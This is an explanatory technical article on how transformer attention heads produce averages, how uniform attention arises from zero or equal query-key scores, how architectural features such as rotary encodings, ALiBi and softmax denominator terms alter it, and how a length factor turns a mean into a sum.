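# How attention layers compute averages and sums over tokens

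## How an attention head combines tokens

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and tokens are the pieces of text they process, such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. For each position in a text, a head assigns a weight to every token it may read and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Usually some tokens get much more weight than others. When all the weights are equal, the head returns a plain mean, from which the rest of the network can calculate proportions and, with some help, counts and sums.

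Researchers are interested in the plain mean partly because they can build a network that computes it exactly. They choose the entries of the network's matrices by hand, without training, and prove what the network computes. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects such constructions from a scattered literature. Averaging is among the simplest (it is listed under "trivial cases"), and several of the others use it.

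### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most current models still use the attention head it defined, with small changes. The head works on vectors, so the network first replaces each token with a list of d numbers (512 in the original model). A text of n tokens becomes n vectors, x_1 to x_n.

The simplest such vector is a one-hot vector, which has a separate coordinate for each kind of token, with a 1 in the coordinate for its own kind and zeros elsewhere. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that in a real language model, the one-hot vector only picks a learned vector out of a table. Hand-built constructions often use one-hot vectors directly because the dot product of two different ones is zero, which keeps different kinds of token completely separate. This requires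 the vector's width, d, to be at least as large as the number of kinds.

The head has three matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and with them it makes three new vectors from each token's vector:

q_i = W_Q x_i  (the query)

k_j = W_K x_j  (the key)

v_j = W_V x_j  (the value)

The head uses a token's query to compute the result at that token's own position. The token's key determines how well it matches the queries of other positions, and its value is what it contributes to the average. Training sets the three matrices that produce these vectors, and the head then uses the same matrices at every position in texts of any length.

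To decide how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j (it multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products). It divides the result by the square root of d_k, the number of coordinates in a query or key. This gives the score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores at a moderate size. If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the original model d_k is 64, so a typical dot product would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by √64 reduces it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger scores would shrink the gradient, which training uses to adjust the matrices, almost to zero.

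A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores for one query into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

The exponential of any number is positive, so every weight is positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights for one query add up to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's always gets about 2.72 times as much weight.

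The head then averages the values with these weights:

h_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_in v_n

The values may have fewer coordinates than the token vectors, so an output matrix, W_O, maps h_i back to width d. The network then adds the result to the position's existing vector, giving x_i + W_O h_i. Because the result is added to the vector instead of replacing it, the earlier contents stay available to later layers. Hand-built constructions commonly use this by having each layer write only into coordinates that are still zero.

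Yang and colleagues point out that the output matrix W_O gives a head no extra power in theory. Multiplying the average by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each value by W_O first, so a construction can fold W_O into W_V. The output matrix matters in practice because a layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model) and uses one output matrix to combine their results. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head that draws on different places for different reasons averages everything into one vector, which blurs the information.

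### A small example

In this example, the text has three tokens, a b c, and each token has four coordinates. The first three are one-hot, and the fourth is left blank to hold the result. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one of the matrix's columns, so a table of queries, keys and values describes the head completely.

| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
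| a | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 |
| b | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 20 |
| c | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 60 |

At position 3 the query is that of c. Its dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Queries have four coordinates, so the head divides by √4 = 2 and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average is

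0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 60 = 16.95.

If W_O writes this number into the blank coordinate, the vector at position 3 becomes (0, 0, 1, 16.95). The vector still identifies the token as c, and now also contains information about the whole text. Although c has by far the largest value, 16.95 is much closer to 10 because c's query best matches a's key.

Position 2 has a different query and so gets different weights. Its scores are 0, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the average is 26.36.

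### The parts around the head

That last figure assumes that position 2 can read the token after it. A language model that writes from left to right must not allow this, because its task is to predict that token. A causal mask prevents it by setting the score s_ij to minus infinity whenever j is greater than i. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get no weight, and the weights of the remaining tokens still add up to 1. With the mask, position 2 reads only a and b, with weights of 0.269 and 0.731, and its average drops to 17.31. Position 1 reads only itself and returns exactly 10.

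Many models also place a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token at the start of every text. It occurs exactly once regardless of the text's length, and every position can attend to it even under a causal mask, which makes it a convenient reference point for constructions.

The formulas so far don't depend on word order, so if the tokens before position i change places, the head computes the same average. Positional encodings add information about order. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines of different wavelengths to each token's vector. Many later models put position into the attention computation itself. Rotary embeddings, for example, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. SFUNatLangLab's lecture slides *Modern LLM Architecture* (2026) list them among the features of Google's PaLM model.

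The heads are followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix, adding a constant after each multiplication. Jurafsky and Martin stress that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. Anything a transformer computes about a whole text, including how often a word occurs, therefore depends on the weighted averages of its heads.

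Layer normalisation rescales a token's vector to a standard size by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. The original transformer did this after each attention or feed-forward layer, but transformers today usually do it before. Many constructions leave normalisation out, as the example above does, or arrange the coordinates so that it does little harm.

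### Why the result is always an average

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, h_i always lies within the range of the values it combines. In the example, the values are 10, 20 and 60, so the head's output is between 10 and 60 whatever its queries and keys are, and it cannot equal their sum, 90. For values with several coordinates, the range becomes the convex hull, for example the segment between two points or the triangle between three. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, an overview from 2026, describes attention as interpolation between the values, never extrapolation beyond them. Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues (2025) show in *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* that under a causal mask, the convex hull at position i is formed only from the values at positions 1 to i.

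*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that if the queries can produce every possible pattern of scores, the head's outputs fill the whole convex hull. But a softmax with finite scores can only approach the corners, because it gives every readable token a weight above zero.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, argued that this confinement is a handicap. For example, a head's output can never be longer than the longest value vector. They also proved that no weighted average of this kind can represent "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, although a network with several heads and layers can. In their experiments, small networks had to pick out a particular token from a sequence of 128, and those with softmax attention learned the task over a narrower range of model sizes and learning rates than those without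 it. However, networks that added up the token vectors did poorly on sequences of half the training length. These were two-layer networks on artificial data, so the results are weak evidence about large language models, but the geometric limit on a head's output applies at any model size.

Dividing by the total is a design choice, and some other architectures skip it. Sieber and colleagues write a family of sequence models in one form, as combinations of value vectors, and in several of them, such as Mamba-2, the coefficients need not add up to 1. Some recent transformers also relax this constraint. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned term to the softmax denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller, who added a constant 1 to the denominator.

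With such a term, the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1. This has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose value is zero, so a head can contribute little when nothing in the text is relevant. In the example, the range would widen from 10–60 to 0–60. The sum of 90 would still lie outside it, because the extra term can only shrink an average.

A softmax attention head averages tokens directly, but a construction has to add something to make it compute a sum. *Transformers*, a chapter of a computer-vision textbook, gives an example in which a network counts the animals in a photo. The tokens are patches of the image, and each patch's vector holds the constant 1 in one coordinate. If the four patches that show an animal's face each get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, that coordinate adds up to 4, the correct count. The chapter describes this scheme before it introduces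 the softmax, which rules it out because softmax weights must add up to 1. With a softmax, the coordinate is 1 for any number of animals, because an average of ones is always 1.

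## Choosing query and key matrices that weight every token equally

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a head weights all tokens equally exactly when its scores for a query are all the same. Suppose position i may read n tokens and s_ij = c for each of them. Then

a_ij = exp(c) / (n × exp(c)) = 1/n

If every score equals the same constant c, then c cancels in the softmax and each of the n tokens gets weight 1/n. This is called uniform attention, and the head returns the mean of the values, (v_1 + … + v_n)/n.

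The standard recipe, which Yang and colleagues give in their collection, is

W_Q = 0, W_K = 0, W_V = I

If the query and key matrices are zero, every query and key is the zero vector, so every score is 0 and each of the n tokens gets weight 1/n. If the value matrix is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the values are the token vectors themselves and the head returns their mean.

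For example, the tokens in the sequence a b a c can have the one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0) for a, (0, 1, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c. The four vectors add up to (2, 1, 1), and dividing by 4 gives the mean, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its entries are the proportions of a, b and c in the sequence. Adding the mean directly to the first token's vector would give (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), which mixes the two. A suitable value or output matrix avoids this by moving the mean into blank coordinates.

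Without a mask, every position gets the same mean. Under a causal mask, position i reads only i tokens, each with weight 1/i, and returns the prefix mean:

| Position | Token | Weight of each readable token | Prefix mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | b | 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | a | 1/3 | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| 4 | c | 1/4 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |

Only the last position returns the mean of the whole sequence. Some constructions use a stricter mask, under which a position attends to the tokens before it but not to itself. Position 4 would then return (0.667, 0.333, 0). Position 1 would have no tokens to attend to, so it needs a separate rule, such as returning zero.

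The prefix mean is also the basis of C-RASP, a small programming language whose only operation across positions is counting over the prefix. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) that each counting operation compiles to a head with W_Q = W_K = 0. The head returns the fraction of positions so far that satisfy a condition, which is enough to compare two counts.

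### Other matrices that give equal scores

Setting both matrices to zero is more than the head needs. The difference between the scores of two tokens j and l is

s_ij − s_il = q_i · (k_j − k_l) / √d_k

A query gives every token equal weight when its dot product with every key is the same. Setting either the query matrix or the key matrix to zero is enough, because every dot product is then 0. Identical keys also work, whatever the query is. The keys can even differ, as long as the differences between them are at right angles to the query. In the earlier example with three tokens, the keys of a and c were (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0), yet b's query, (1, 1, −1, −1), gave both a weight of 0.212.

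For one-hot tokens, the matrix M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_k contains all the possible scores (ᵀ swaps rows and columns). The entry in row a and column b is the score between a query from token a and a key from token b. The head weights every token equally on every text exactly when the entries within each row of M are all equal. M can be zero even when neither W_Q nor W_K is, for example if queries are nonzero only in the first half of their coordinates and keys only in the second half.

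Many implementations also add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to queries and keys. A key bias b_K adds q_i · b_K to every score for the same query, so it cancels in the softmax. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that the key bias is redundant and confirms it in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation. A query bias b_Q does not cancel, because it adds b_Q · k_j, which can differ from token to token. Setting W_Q to zero can therefore leave the weights unequal unless b_Q is also zero. Setting W_K to zero gives equal weights whatever the biases are, because every key then equals b_K.

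### What training does to a uniform head

All these choices compute the same mean, but they behave differently if the network goes on to train. Let g_ij be the gradient of the loss with respect to the score s_ij, meaning how fast the network's error rises as that score rises. Since s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k, the chain rule gives

gradient for q_i = (g_i1 k_1 + … + g_in k_n) / √d_k

gradient for k_j = (g_1j q_1 + … + g_nj q_n) / √d_k

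The gradient for W_Q is the sum over positions of (gradient for q_i) x_iᵀ, and the gradient for W_K is the same sum with k_i in place of q_i. Because attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, the gradient for W_Q contains the keys as a factor, and the gradient for W_K contains the queries.

If W_Q and W_K are both zero, their gradients are zero for any data and any loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes them, and the head keeps weighting every token equally, although W_V and W_O can still change. If only W_Q is zero, its gradient contains the non-zero keys, so the first update generally changes it. W_K has zero gradient in that first step but gets a non-zero one as soon as the queries are no longer zero.

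The gradient for q_i is also zero when all the keys equal the same non-zero vector k. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change its weights, so the loss gradients with respect to those scores sum to zero: g_i1 + … + g_in = 0. The gradient for q_i is this sum times k / √d_k. Training can still change W_K if the queries are non-zero.

| Starting point | First gradient for W_Q | First gradient for W_K | Can the head leave uniform attention? |
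|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q = 0 and W_K = 0 | zero | zero | no |
| W_Q = 0, keys differ | generally non-zero | zero | yes |
| W_K = 0, non-zero queries | zero | generally non-zero | yes |
| Identical non-zero keys, non-zero queries | zero | generally non-zero | yes |
| W_Q = 0, identical non-zero keys | zero | zero | no |

The entries that read "generally non-zero" also depend on the values. Let u_ij be the dot product of v_j with the gradient for the head's result h_i. It measures how fast the loss rises as the head includes more of v_j. Differentiating the softmax at equal weights gives

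g_ij = (u_ij − average of u_i1, …, u_in) / n

Training thus raises the scores of tokens whose values would reduce the loss more than the average token's would. If all the values are the same, as they are when W_V is zero, every g_ij is zero. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) reaches a related result for randomly initialised networks on very long inputs, where query and key gradients vanish if attention is uniform and maps every input token to the same output.

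*Tensor Programs V* (2022) recommends starting with W_Q = 0 so that the initial scores are the same in small and large models. Its method tunes settings such as the learning rate on a small model and then uses them in a large one. Under its scaling rules, random initial scores are noticeable in a small model but almost disappear in a very wide one. With W_Q = 0, the scores are exactly 0 at any width, and they generally become non-zero after one gradient step.

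The frozen case arises because the scores depend on the product of two separate matrices, W_Q and W_K. Some theoretical work replaces this product with a single trainable matrix. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) does this and shows that the gradient at zero can then direct attention to the right tokens, provided the previous layer encodes the necessary associations.

Two separate matrices that are very small but not zero also escape. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analysed a one-layer transformer on data in which each token depends only on the one before. They found a point at which W_Q = W_K = 0 and every gradient vanishes, but it is a saddle point, where the slightest push in the right direction grows. Near it, if p and q are the sizes of W_Q and W_K along the critical direction,

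dp/dt = c q and dq/dt = c p, with c > 0

The sum p + q grows like exp(ct), while the difference p − q decays towards zero. Matrices that start at size ε take a time of about log(1/ε)/c to become large, and attention then shifts towards the most frequent token. Making the starting values a million times smaller instead of a thousand times smaller only doubles this time, but matrices that start at exactly zero never grow.

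Even if attention would eventually move away from uniform weights, training may end first. In experiments for *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), which combined dot-product attention with an older recurrent network, attention kept converging to uniform weights until the query weights were initialised differently. Nothing else fixed the problem. The paper suggests that the initial weights may have been too small to produce visible differences in attention. A head that looks uniform after training may therefore have failed to learn anything else, rather than having learned to average.

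### When the scores are only nearly equal

Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so it is useful to know how much small differences matter. Suppose the scores for a query span at most δ, from a lowest score m to a highest score of at most m + δ. The numerator of any weight is then at most exp(m + δ), and the denominator is at least n × exp(m). Dividing one by the other gives the upper bound below, and the same argument with the extremes exchanged gives the lower bound:

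exp(−δ)/n ≤ a_ij ≤ exp(δ)/n

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this bound in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* to explain why attention spreads out over long inputs. With 100 tokens, an equal share is 1%. A spread of δ = 0.1 keeps every weight between 0.90% and 1.11%, while δ = 1 allows weights from 0.37% to 2.72%.

The mean is usually more accurate than the individual weights. According to a lemma in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), the absolute differences between two sets of softmax weights add up to at most half the range of the differences between their scores. Uniform attention has equal scores, so when the scores span a range of δ, the weights differ from uniform by at most δ/2 in total. The total excess on some tokens equals the total shortfall on others, so if the values lie between 0 and 1, the average is off by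 at most δ/4, which is 0.025 for δ = 0.1 and 0.25 for δ = 1.

A head can come close to these limits. Suppose half the tokens have value 1 and the rest have value 0, and each token with value 1 has a score δ higher than the others. The true mean is 0.5, but the head returns 0.525 for δ = 0.1 and 0.731 for δ = 1.

Making the text longer does not remove this error. Veličković and colleagues show that if the spread stays bounded, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the text grows. But the weights can still differ by a factor of exp(δ) at any length. In the example with δ = 1, the head returns 0.731 for both ten tokens and a million.

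Limiting the lengths of the queries and keys limits the spread δ. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that if queries are no longer than R_q and keys no longer than R_k, no score can exceed R_q R_k / √d_k in absolute value. δ is therefore at most twice that. With d_k = 64, keeping R_q R_k below 0.4 keeps δ below 0.1. Ordinary queries and keys, whose coordinates have variance 1, are each about 8 long, which raises the bound on δ to about 16.

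Veličković and colleagues measured the spreads in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. With a spread of 5.69, one token can get almost 300 times as much weight as another. But the smallest spread in the larger model was 0.09, which keeps every weight within 10% of an equal share.

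Some theoretical models multiply all scores by log n so that attention stays focused when the input is long. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling. Scores of exactly zero remain zero, but a gap of δ between the highest and lowest scores becomes δ log n, so the largest ratio between two weights rises from exp(δ) to n^δ. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, one token can weigh about twice as much as another, compared with 11% more without the scaling.

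### What real architectures change

Many models add to the plain attention formula, and some additions prevent a uniform average even when the query and key matrices are right. The table shows what five heads return at position 4 of the sequence `a b a c`. Each would return the correct mean under the plain formula.

| Head | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scores, nothing added | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
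| Constant non-zero queries and keys, rotary encoding | 0.339 | 0.079 | 0.582 |
| Zero query-key scores, penalty of 0.5 per token of distance | 0.378 | 0.167 | 0.455 |
| Zero scores, four unmasked padding tokens in front | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Zero scores, extra term of 1 in the softmax denominator | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

**Rotary encodings**, often called RoPE, divide queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes q_i · R^(j−i) k_j / √d_k, where R rotates each pair by its angle for one token. If a pair is (1, 1) in both the query and the key, and it turns by an angle θ per token, it contributes 2 cos(θ(j − i)) to the dot product, so identical keys have different scores at different distances. The head in the table has one pair, with θ = 1 radian. Real heads have many pairs, with default speeds from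 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) plotted the scores for queries and keys made entirely of ones and found that the scores tended to fall with distance. Even with identical keys, a head can attend mainly to the previous token instead of averaging over all of them. In one of their constructions, this happens because the query is a copy of the shared key, rotated to line up best with the key one position back.

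With rotary position embeddings, setting either the query or the key matrix to zero still weights every token equally, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. Constant keys also give equal weights in models that rotate only some of the coordinates, if the queries and keys are non-zero only in the unrotated ones. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes both this partial rotation and the extreme case in which every angle is zero, which is equivalent to no positional encoding (NoPE).

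NoPE layers have become common in large models. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, recent designs tended to use rotary encodings in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and NoPE in layers that attend to the whole text, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) uses NoPE everywhere. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 535-billion-parameter model from Marin (November 2026) that applies rotary encodings to half of each head in its local layers and uses none in its global layers.

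The original transformer added positional patterns to the token vectors. Zero query and key matrices keep these patterns out of the scores, but a key matrix that gives all one-hot tokens the same key may give them different keys once the patterns are added.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) gives distant tokens less weight by subtracting m(i − j) from the score between the token at position i and an earlier token at position j. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) writes this penalty as a separate term added after the query-key product, so setting the query and key matrices to zero does not remove it. Each step back then multiplies the weight by exp(−m). For m = 0.5, the latest token gets at least 39% of the weight, however long the text is.

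A small penalty has little effect in a short text. The penalty's spread over n tokens is m(n − 1), so with m = 0.001 and 100 tokens it is 0.099, and the bounds for δ = 0.1 apply. A head could cancel the penalty completely only if the token vectors contained the position number j, so that the keys could add the opposite term, −mj. The other part of the penalty, −mi, is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

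Other models learn their position-dependent terms. According to Raschka's notes, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has a relative-position bias. If the queries or keys are all zero, such a bias alone determines the weights, so the weights are equal only if the learned bias is the same at every distance.

A sliding-window layer reads only the most recent tokens, so a head that weights those tokens equally returns a moving average. In three out of four layers of the Marin model, that average covers at most 2,048 tokens. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* reports that 46 of the 138 entries in a catalogue of model designs mix local and global layers.

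Fourteen of the 138 entries use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a learned component chooses the tokens that each query attends to. Three of the fourteen also mix local and global layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 24 of its 93 layers and selects up to 2,048 tokens per query. In those layers, a head with W_Q = 0 would weight the selected tokens equally, but on texts longer than 2,048 tokens it would average only the selected tokens, and the result could differ considerably from the mean over the whole text. The other 69 layers use a form of linear attention, which has no softmax, so the derivation of equal weights does not apply to them.

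**Padding.** Software often processes several texts at once and pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. A uniform head would weight these the same as real tokens, so the mask has to exclude them. *FlashBias* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds minus infinity to the padding's scores, as a causal mask does to the scores of later tokens. A causal mask already keeps padding at the end of a text from affecting the real tokens, but not padding at the beginning. The mask normally leaves a BOS token readable, so that token counts as one of the n tokens.

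Raschka's *Chapter 4 Concept Guides* describes QK-Norm, a technique for stabilising training that rescales queries and keys before the rotary encoding. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, with a small constant ε added under the root to prevent division by zero. Zero vectors stay zero and identical keys stay identical, but a tiny non-zero query grows to a standard size unless it is so small that ε dominates. With QK-Norm, making W_Q small is therefore not a reliable way to make attention nearly uniform.

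QK-Norm also makes it easier for a head to leave uniform attention. When a query is zero, the rescaling multiplies gradients by 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 0.000001. If the query and key matrices are both zero, their gradients are still zero, so the head keeps weighting every token equally.

Layer normalisation can cause a different problem for constructions that get identical keys from a coordinate that is always 1. Token vectors can have different standard deviations, so normalising them can give this coordinate different values for different tokens. Query and key matrices that are all zeros still weight every token equally.

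**Extra terms in the denominator.** The learned term in the softmax denominator of GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash also affects a uniform head. In GPT-OSS, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, the term comes from one extra score per head, b, which takes part in the softmax, and the head then discards its share without rescaling the others. With zero scores, every token gets

1 / (n + exp(b))

The weights are still equal, but they add up to less than 1, so the head returns the mean multiplied by n/(n + exp(b)). For b = 3, that factor is 0.17 for 4 tokens and 0.98 for 1,000. The result therefore depends on the length of the text as well as its composition.

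If every token has the score c, each weight is 1/(n + exp(b − c)), so c does not cancel as it would in an ordinary softmax. A large c makes the extra term exp(b − c) negligible. A key bias is no longer redundant either, because the constant it adds to a query's scores does not cancel. In a layer with rotary encodings, though, a constant non-zero score is difficult to obtain because the rotation makes scores vary with distance.

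### Averaging over chosen tokens

Uniform attention averages over every readable token. To average only some of them, a construction can give the chosen tokens a higher score. Proofs often use an idealised version called average-hard attention, or saturated attention. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) defines it as sharing all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score, so if m tokens tie, each gets 1/m and the rest get 0.

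Suppose a sequence has four tokens with values 10, 20, 30 and 60, and one coordinate of each token vector is a marker, set to 1 at positions 1 and 3 and to 0 at the others. W_K copies this marker into the key, and the query is always 1. The scores are then 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the head averages the values of the highest-scoring tokens, returning (10 + 30)/2 = 20. If no token has the marker, all four tie at 0 and the head returns their overall mean, 30. Anyone designing such a head has to rule out this case or detect it separately.

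When all scores are equal, average-hard attention and softmax give every token the same weight, so zero query and key matrices work for both. They do not work for unique-hard attention, another idealisation, because it breaks ties by choosing a single token, such as the leftmost.

With unequal scores, a softmax can only approximate average-hard attention. Multiplying W_Q by a factor β widens the gap between marked and unmarked tokens to β. If m of n tokens have the marker, the unmarked ones together still get a share of

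(n − m) / (m exp(β) + n − m)

In the example, tokens without the marker get 27% of the weight for β = 1, and the head returns 25.4 instead of 20. For β = 10 they get 0.005%, and the head returns 20.001. But if only two tokens in a million have the marker, a gap of 10 leaves 96% of the weight on the others. The gap has to grow roughly with log n to keep that share small.

The log n scaling that Jiang and colleagues use provides this growth. It turns an original gap of γ into γ log n, so the unmarked tokens' share is at most n^(1−γ)/m, which shrinks towards zero if γ is greater than 1. Yang and colleagues point out that a large enough gap also works on a computer with limited precision, because the exponential rounds to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 110 is enough, and the softmax then gives the marked tokens equal weights and the others none.

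## Choosing the value matrix and turning the average into a sum

Once the weights are equal, a head's result depends only on its values. A uniform head returns

h = (W_V x_1 + … + W_V x_n)/n = W_V × (x_1 + … + x_n)/n

so it makes no difference whether W_V acts on each token or on the mean. The value matrix does two jobs: it selects which features of the tokens go into the average, and it sets their scale.

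### Selecting what to average

Each row of W_V produces one coordinate of the value. With one-hot vectors for a, b and c, a row lists the number each kind of token contributes. The table shows what different choices return on `a b a c`.

| W_V | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | the histogram divided by n |
| (1 0 0) | 0.5 | fraction of a |
| (1 1 0) | 0.75 | fraction of tokens that are a or b |
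| (1 −1 0) | 0.25 | fraction of a minus fraction of b |

The last result is positive whenever a is more common than b, whatever the length of the text.

This also works when token vectors aren't one-hot. A row that gives 1 for a and 0 for every other kind of token exists as long as a's vector is not a linear combination of the others. This condition cannot hold for every kind when the vocabulary is larger than the vectors' width.

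W_V can only compute fixed weighted sums of coordinates, so it cannot combine two features into a condition such as "capitalised and at the start of a line". An earlier feed-forward layer has to compute such a condition. If p and q are features equal to 0 or 1, that layer can write max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1, into a spare coordinate. W_V can then select that coordinate.

If the model adds positional encodings to the token vectors, the average includes them unless W_V removes them. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a trained model in which they remain. A head in its first layer averages almost uniformly over the prefix. After W_V and W_O, each token's contribution is almost exactly the sum of a constant vector, a vector for its kind and a vector for its position. The interaction between kind and position accounts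 for less than 0.002% of the variance. Because the walker's location is the sum of its steps, the part of the average that comes from the kinds of token is, at position t, a linear function of the walker's coordinates divided by t.

### From the mean to the sum at a fixed length

If every text has exactly N tokens, multiplying the value matrix by N cancels the division:

(N W_V x_1 + … + N W_V x_N)/N = W_V x_1 + … + W_V x_N

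On `a b a c`, N is 4. The row (1 0 0) gives the fraction of a's, 0.5. The row (4 0 0) gives the values 4, 0, 4 and 0, whose mean is 2, the number of a's. With W_V = 4I, the head returns the whole histogram, (2, 1, 1). The result is still an average within the range of the values, but that range is now 0 to 4.

Alberti, Dern and colleagues (2023), in *Sumformer*, use this construction in a proof about what transformers can represent. Feed-forward layers first turn each token x_i into the vector

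(1, x_i, φ(x_i), 0)

where φ(x_i) is a list of features computed from that token alone. The query and key matrices read only the constant 1, so all scores are equal. The value matrix is zero except for one block, n·I, which copies the features into the blank coordinates and multiplies them by n. After the network adds the head's result to the existing vector, every position contains

(1, x_i, φ(x_i), φ(x_1) + … + φ(x_n))

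and further feed-forward layers compute the output from the token and the sum. The proof shows that one attention layer is enough to approximate any continuous function that treats tokens the same regardless of their order (if the inputs change places, the outputs change places with them). An earlier proof needed a number of attention layers that grew exponentially with the size of a token's vector.

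The theorem covers texts of one fixed length n, so the value matrix can contain n. The main difficulty is the number of features. The version of the proof with continuous features needs (n + d)!/(n! d!) − 1 of them for tokens with d coordinates. For d = 4, that is 125 features for 5 tokens and about 4.6 million for 100.

### Where to put the factor

The factor does not have to be in the value matrix. Writing m for the mean of the token vectors,

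W_O (N W_V) m = (N W_O) W_V m

so the output matrix can hold it instead. The next layer can hold it too, if it multiplies by N the columns of its first matrix that read the head's result. This follows from a lemma in Yang and colleagues' collection, which says that a linear map before or after a layer can become part of the layer's own matrices. If several later layers read the mean, each of them needs the factor. The query and key matrices can't supply it, because the weights always add up to 1.

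Dividing the factor between two matrices keeps their entries smaller. For N = 10,000, W_V and W_O can each contribute a factor of 100.

All these choices compute the same function, but they can train differently. Suppose a later layer multiplies the head's result by a vector w. If the result is N times larger, so is the gradient for w. One step of plain gradient descent then changes the output N² times as much, or 10,000 times for N = 100.

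Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, compared sums and means in a related setting, pooling, where a model combines its final token vectors into one vector for a small classifier. With GPT-2, averaging reached 68.6% accuracy on a set of tweets and summing reached 64.1%. With a small time-series model on electrocardiograms, summing reached 80.4% and averaging reached 65.2%. They suggest that sums sometimes did better on time series because larger vectors produce stronger gradients, and so faster learning under the same training settings. The 65.2% was identical in every run and for two other pooling methods, so those classifiers may have learned only to pick the more common class.

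The factor of N also multiplies any error in the mean. For values between 0 and 1, the earlier bound of δ/4 on the error from unequal scores becomes Nδ/4 for the sum. To guarantee that the sum rounds to the right whole number, δ has to be below 2/N, which is 0.02 for 100 tokens and 0.002 for 1,000.

### Why a fixed factor fits only one length

If a head has the factor N but the text has n tokens, it returns

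(N/n) × (W_V x_1 + … + W_V x_n)

which is the true sum multiplied by N/n. The table shows a head with N = 4 that counts a's.

| Text | Length | Number of a's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `a b a c` | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| `a b a c a b a c` | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| `a b a c` repeated 100 times | 400 | 200 | 2 |

The result is always 2 because half the tokens are a's in every text. Even a one-token difference in length can make the count wrong. If a head built for 100 tokens receives 99, of which 50 are a's, it returns 50.505, which rounds to 51. Rounding gives the right count C only if C × |N − n|/n is less than 1/2.

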